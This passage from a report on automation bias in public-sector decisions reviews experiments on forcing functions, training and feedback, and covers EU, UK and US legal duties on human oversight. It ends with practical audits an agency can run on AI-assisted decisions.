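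The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score prompted them to look at other information, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone. Since every team had the same freedom and access to records, the trial cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. Because the trial measured children's injuries, it shows that decisions improved but not how many wrong scores the teams caught.

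### How to tell whether a remedy works

An agency that wants to reduce overtrust could simply tell officials to be suspicious. They would then reject more wrong recommendations, but probably more correct ones too. The aim should be appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. If an official has only two options, such as paying or refusing, then

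share of right decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × r,

where p is the share of recommendations that are correct, a is the share of correct recommendations that officials follow, and r is the share of wrong recommendations that they reject. In the invented example below, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are correct.

| | Correct advice followed, of 900 | Wrong advice rejected, of 100 | Overrides | Right decisions |
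|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials before any remedy | 855 | 20 | 65 | 875 |
| After a general warning | 765 | 40 | 175 | 805 |
| After practice in spotting errors | 855 | 40 | 85 | 895 |
| Officials who never override | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

The warning and the practice each double the number of errors officials catch, but the warning makes their decisions worse overall. An agency that judged the two by counting overrides would think the warning had worked best. Even after the practice, these officials make slightly fewer correct decisions than they would by always following the system, because they reject 45 correct recommendations while catching 40 wrong ones.

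That might still be worthwhile if some mistakes are more serious than others. Wrongly refusing someone money for food can do more harm than wrongly paying a small advance. An agency therefore needs to know both rates for each kind of recommendation and judge how bad each mistake is.

### Explanations and deciding first

Developers often add explanations, hoping to help officials spot faulty reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people catch more errors if the software also makes them stop and think. They analysed results from 199 of the people they recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system gave suggestions, but in a quarter of the scored questions it missed the main source of carbohydrate.

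Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Psychologists call such interventions cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick, habitual judgement. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate calculated from the other two.

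| | No AI | Immediate suggestion with explanation | Suggestion with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI system was wrong, participants who saw an explanation immediately did far worse than those without AI, even though the ingredient they overlooked was visible in the photograph. Forcing functions recovered about half of the lost accuracy. No participants saw suggestions without explanations, so this experiment cannot show whether the explanations themselves did harm. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and accepted more wrong advice as a result.

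Forcing functions did not significantly improve accuracy across all the questions. If the estimate in the last row is right, they helped people reject wrong advice but also made them follow correct advice less often. If those effects stayed the same size, forcing functions would improve overall accuracy only for a system that is right less than about 80% of the time. An agency with a more accurate system might still want them for decisions where accepting a wrong recommendation does serious harm.

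The three forcing functions did about equally well, so this experiment is not evidence that deciding first works best. Better evidence for deciding first comes from *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments, participants judged defendants and saw advice from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong advice affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it first.

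Officials who form a view before seeing the software's advice have something to compare it with. In the invented case of the 58-year-old claimant, an official who read her bank record before seeing the flag would have to ask why the flag contradicted their own conclusion. But deciding first helps only if the official looks at the evidence. A rushed official could enter "approve" for every claim and then change the answer whenever a flag appeared.

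People may also resist the extra effort. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the software more complex with forcing functions. The full task included choosing the best replacement. When the AI system was wrong on this task, forcing functions helped people who enjoy demanding mental work (11% correct, compared with 2% with explanations) but did not significantly help other people (6%, compared with 3%). *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

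Another approach is to make people consider the opposite answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and let them consult GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time on these questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

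Looking things up did not reliably help either. In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment with better results and concluded that its participants had probably done well because they had knowledge the model lacked. Allegheny's screeners had a similar advantage when they knew facts about a family that were missing from the tool. This advantage will be harder to keep on general factual questions as models improve, but models will still lack information that nobody has recorded, such as an unlogged phone call.

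### Evidence on training

General AI training could help officials understand what a score means and remind them that it can be wrong. Encouragingly, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues note that West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI, including those who study English or politics. The study therefore had no untrained cadets for comparison. The public also took the test earlier, for another study, so people's general familiarity with AI may have changed before the cadets took it in May 2025.

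*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 20-hour course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District. The course covers how generative AI works, how to prompt it, which tools to use and how to apply them at work. One of its five classes is about limits, risks and ethics. After the course began, average processing time fell by 18.2% in a unit of the health department and by 50% in a unit of the economic development department.

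Faster processing is weak evidence that officials catch errors, since they can also save time by checking less. The health unit's report recorded no AI-related problems, but it would also have recorded none if staff had missed them. Neither unit had a comparison group without training. The second unit put every AI-assisted draft through a compulsory three-step review, which could have caught errors whether or not staff had taken the course. Gomes acknowledges having designed the method, taught the course and managed both units.

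Skitka tested training more directly in a flight simulator. Teaching students about automation errors helped them reject the aid's wrong instructions but not notice events it missed. If officials are similar, training might help them question a wrong fraud flag but do little to help them notice a child at risk whom the system scored as low risk. Buçinca and colleagues report that in medicine, interventions at the moment of decision have improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about biases in advance.

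To test training properly, an agency could randomly choose which officials take a course first. A few months later, it could give everyone the same set of old cases, including some with wrong AI recommendations, and count how often each group followed the right and wrong ones. The delay matters because officials may be unusually careful right after the training.

### Practice on known errors

Practice on a tool's known errors is more specific than general training. Suppose a fraud model often flags people because of outdated links between bank accounts and households. Officials could work through 40 old claims, ten of them with this fault, and find out after each decision whether they were right. They would learn to open the bank record for this kind of flag. They would also see many correct flags, which should discourage them from rejecting every flag.

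This approach can only prepare officials for errors that someone has already found. In 2016, nobody could have taught Allegheny's screeners about the faulty database queries, because the county did not know about them. The screeners needed a habit of reading the records, whatever the score. When a fault is known, repairing the software may also be cheaper than training hundreds of people to work around it.

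Repeated use of an AI system may not be enough to teach officials to catch its errors. In The Parliament Magazine, a researcher describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much poor advice they followed or how obvious its flaws were. But it rightly proposes testing whether people can use good advice and ignore or correct bad advice.

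### Feedback and accountability

Officials cannot easily learn when to trust a tool if they never find out how their cases turned out. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's screeners did not learn what happened to families after making their recommendations, whether or not an investigation followed. An agency could regularly send each official a summary of how many flags turned out to be right, including flags the official rejected. As with bail decisions, the summary would lack some outcomes because the official's decision prevented them.

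Showing officials only an AI system's failures could lead them to rely on it too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and some studies in which people preferred human judgement even when they knew the algorithm was more accurate. A single story about a ruined family is easier to remember than 90 correct recommendations. A warning may also have no effect, as with the professionals who followed a discriminatory AI system as often as others followed a fair one.

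Accountability can give officials a reason to use what they know. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which having to answer to other people reduced automation bias, but do not say by how much. The effect probably depends on what officials have to answer for. Managers who judge outcomes may punish a careful decision that turns out badly, while those who judge the process ask whether the official opened the bank record, compared the dates and gave a sensible reason.

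An agency could ask officials for their reasons in a random tenth of cases, whether or not they agree with the software, instead of only when they disagree. If a justification takes 20 minutes, this would add an average of two minutes per case, and officials could no longer avoid the paperwork by agreeing.

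## Legal duties on oversight and the case for checks above the individual official

Agencies can usually choose whether to train their officials, test them on old cases or tell them how their decisions turned out. Some laws now limit that choice, but most of these laws concern the person who reviews the output. Some serious faults, such as unequal referral rates, show up only in figures that no single official has.

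### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets some of its strictest rules for uses it lists as high-risk. These uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and helping police assess whether someone will reoffend.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and reject or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

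The word "necessary" is open to interpretation. Polish job-centre counsellors had the authority to change a profile but little time to think about it. A regulator would have to decide whether such conditions count as enough support. Neither article requires an agency to prove that its overseers catch errors. The experiment with HR and banking professionals suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

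Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | New systems | Systems for public authorities already on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Developers and users of any AI system | In force | In force |
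| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Developers of listed high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |
| Assign competent, trained overseers with authority (Article 26) | Users of listed high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |

The dates in the last column apply only if the developer does not significantly change the design. They depend on when the developer first sold that model, not when an agency bought it. A benefits agency could therefore install a product in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

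### A weaker duty to teach staff

Until July 2026, Article 4 required organisations to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

The European Union's lawmakers explain in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and created extra work, particularly for small firms. They think AI literacy should be a priority with or without the threat of legal penalties. Another, practical argument for the change is that nobody has shown that general AI courses make officials much better at catching errors, so a strict duty might have led many officials to earn certificates without gaining much skill.

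The burden on small firms is a poor reason to ask less of a national tax authority. An agency could arguably meet the new duty in Article 4 with a short video, even if its officials still took a score of 0.80 as proof of fraud. This weakness matters more because Article 4 is the only one of the three duties that applies before December 2027, and for many existing systems it will be the only one until August 2030.

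Weakening the duty may still make little practical difference, because the old duty was already limited to an organisation's "best extent" and the Act did not define a "sufficient" level. The European Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and much depends on what they contain. If they include showing officials how often a flag is correct, the weaker duty could be more useful than the old one.

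### UK law and the duty to inquire

In the UK, the main safeguards apply when no person is meaningfully involved. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has covered significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The person affected has the right to receive information about the decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

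These rights do not extend to a decision in which an official was meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced it. Agencies therefore have a reason to describe their officials' involvement as meaningful. When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the agency presume the system is making the decisions and organise its oversight accordingly.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older judge-made rule fills part of the gap. It comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, and the education secretary ordered the council to carry out the previous council's plan to replace the schools. But he had not found out whether the council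 could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers. Lord Diplock, one of the judges who ruled against him, held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

Huq argues that when an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, those reasonable steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more heavily an authority relies on the system, the more it needs to find out. In the case of the 58-year-old claimant, the department would need to check her household and also find out how often flags like hers are correct.

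Courts have so far given authorities a lot of freedom under this rule. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review when fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because a decision that depends heavily on a system may be irrational if the authority knows nothing about the system's reliability. Huq's approach would leave the legal test unchanged, but an authority that had made a few weak inquiries might still win.

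The legal duty rests with the public authority, so one team could establish how reliable the flags are and tell everyone who reviews them, without every caseworker having to study machine learning. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson warns councils that they may struggle to defend decisions if they cannot explain the quality of key inputs. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether the Tameside duty and equality law could also support a challenge to a public body that fails to collect information about how its decisions work overall. Such a challenge might matter to claimants at DWP, which lacks the data to test its advances model for bias by race or sex.

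A claimant can bring such a challenge only after learning that software influenced the decision, and DWP does not tell even its reviewers when this has happened. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

### Rules in the United States

According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. A White House memo of April 2025, M-25-21, tells agencies to adopt AI faster but also sets minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing before launch, continued monitoring, trained operators and human oversight.

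The memo covers federal agencies, so it does not bind Allegheny County or Kentucky's judges. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing their own rules, which include lists of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. Spatola, a social psychologist, welcomes these rules but warns that human review can turn into "procedural theater" if reviewers have no real chance to question the output.

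### The argument against relying on officials

Green takes this criticism further in a 2022 survey of 41 policies, of which 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who clicks a button. Discretion does not help much if people tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. The policies that require meaningful involvement don't define it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the system and avoid depending on it. However, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

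Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, so oversight is likely to be difficult. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 and called the monitor's task "impossible".

Green's second objection is that human oversight makes poor tools look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Green finds this circular. If a score must not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may change sentences, the Supreme Court still had to deal with its doubts about the tool's accuracy.

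Oversight can also shift blame onto the officials who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief later blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers probably should have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen the software. The Joint Committee on Human Rights sees a similar problem for organisations that use AI systems, because developers can pass liability on to them.

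Green wants agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all, and Green thinks police use of facial recognition never is. It would also have to show that the tool is accurate and fair enough, and that the decision does not mainly require individual discretion. If officials are to oversee the tool, the agency would run experiments to test whether they can, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. Finally, it would publish the results and need approval from the public or an elected body. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

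### What individual review still adds

Evidence published since 2022 makes Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms look too sweeping. In the randomised trial of child-protection teams, for example, the teams probably did better than the risk score would have alone. Green also acknowledged in the review that Allegheny's staff had overridden many erroneous scores. The evidence still supports the more modest claim that an agency should not assume its officials can oversee algorithms.

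Bainbridge's problem is also less serious for errors of fact. An official can see that a bank record is out of date or that a child's father is in jail without being better than the software at prediction. Someone would need to read the 58-year-old claimant's file to correct her decision, because an audit of the whole system would leave her case among the mistakes the agency expects.

A person affected by a decision may also want to explain her situation to someone who can change it. A hearing has some value even if the decision stays the same, because it gives her reasons and a chance to dispute them. Soonavala and Tracey (2025), in *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight*, use research on front-line workers to argue for keeping people involved when software helps decide who gets scarce housing. Green does not propose removing officials either.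 The disagreement is mostly about whether having officials involved should be enough to justify using a tool.

Review by institutions can also become a formality. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades after exams were cancelled, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements.

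Procedures can also be slow. Caputo describes a revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles that took three years to change one number and required officials to process 700,000 comments. If every AI tool needed similar approval, its developer might replace it before the process ended. Caputo also argues that American courts have increasingly checked whether agencies followed the right steps because they find it hard to judge whether a technical decision was sound.

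Green asks others for proof but gives only examples of public approval, with no evidence that it keeps faulty tools out. Caputo proposes a lighter process in which agencies would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and seek fresh approval only when an update materially changed the system. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards. This would spread the cost of one audit over many decisions, but the audit's value would depend on the standards. An audit that measured only overall accuracy, like the 2010 evaluation of COMPAS, could miss unequal error rates between groups.

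### Checks an agency can run

The most important check is an audit of outcomes by group. The agency takes a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases, and reviewers who cannot see the flag or the original decision work out the right decision. The agency then compares how many people in each group the system flagged, how many of those flags were right, and how many people with valid claims it flagged. Using separate reviewers avoids a weakness of DWP's fairness assessment, which relied on refusals by DWP's own officials. The agency should also publish the counts so that outsiders can find mistakes in its analysis.

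An agency can collect enough cases to detect a modest racial gap much faster than any one official can. One judge would need nearly five years to collect the required 2,500 cases, while fifty judges would need only about five weeks, though the agency would still have to wait for the outcomes.

Detecting bias also requires knowing which group people belong to. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, organisations that use AI may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The regulation does not oblige these organisations to look for bias.

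An agency can measure whether officials catch errors by adding invented test cases to their queue. Suppose it adds 100 claims with wrong flags and 100 with correct ones over three months. If officials clear 40 of the wrong flags and five of the correct ones, they are catching about 40% of this kind of error, with a margin of roughly ten percentage points. With only 20 wrong flags and eight caught, the true figure could be from about 20% to 60%. The agency can also send the same claim to different officials under different names to test whether they accept a flag more readily for some groups.

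The invented claims used as test cases have to look real, and no real claimant should lose money because of one. Staff should know that the agency uses them, and managers should use the results to fix the review process before they blame anyone for a missed error. The agency should repeat the tests, because Spatola found that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers. When these systems later made mistakes, people were worse at noticing even obvious ones.

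Override rates and review times take less work to monitor because the software can record them automatically. An override rate means little without the tool's error rate, but a sudden fall or a difference between groups is worth investigating. Review times can show that a check did not happen. If it takes at least three minutes to open and read a bank record, and officials close half of the flagged claims within one minute, then nobody read the records for those claims. A long review proves much less, since the official may have been doing something else. Managers should not set a minimum review time as a target, because officials could meet it by leaving files open.

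These checks achieve little unless someone can suspend the tool. An agency should name that person in advance, preferably someone whose budget does not depend on the savings, and decide which results would trigger a review. Suppose DWP had set a minimum of 50% correct flags for its housing benefit tool. The pilot would have passed with 64%, but the 37% in 2020-21 would have triggered a review. DWP might have kept the tool, since full checks still saved more than they cost, but it would have had to explain the drop and tell councils about it. When the AI Act's postponed duties take effect, organisations will also have to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

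Staff need a way to keep working while the tool is off, for example by reviewing a random sample of claims. The agency also has to find the people the fault has already harmed. Australia's government did not do this after losing individual appeals over Robodebt. An agency that discovers outdated bank links in one claimant's file should check other claimants' files for the same fault, because many of the people affected will not know why they were refused.
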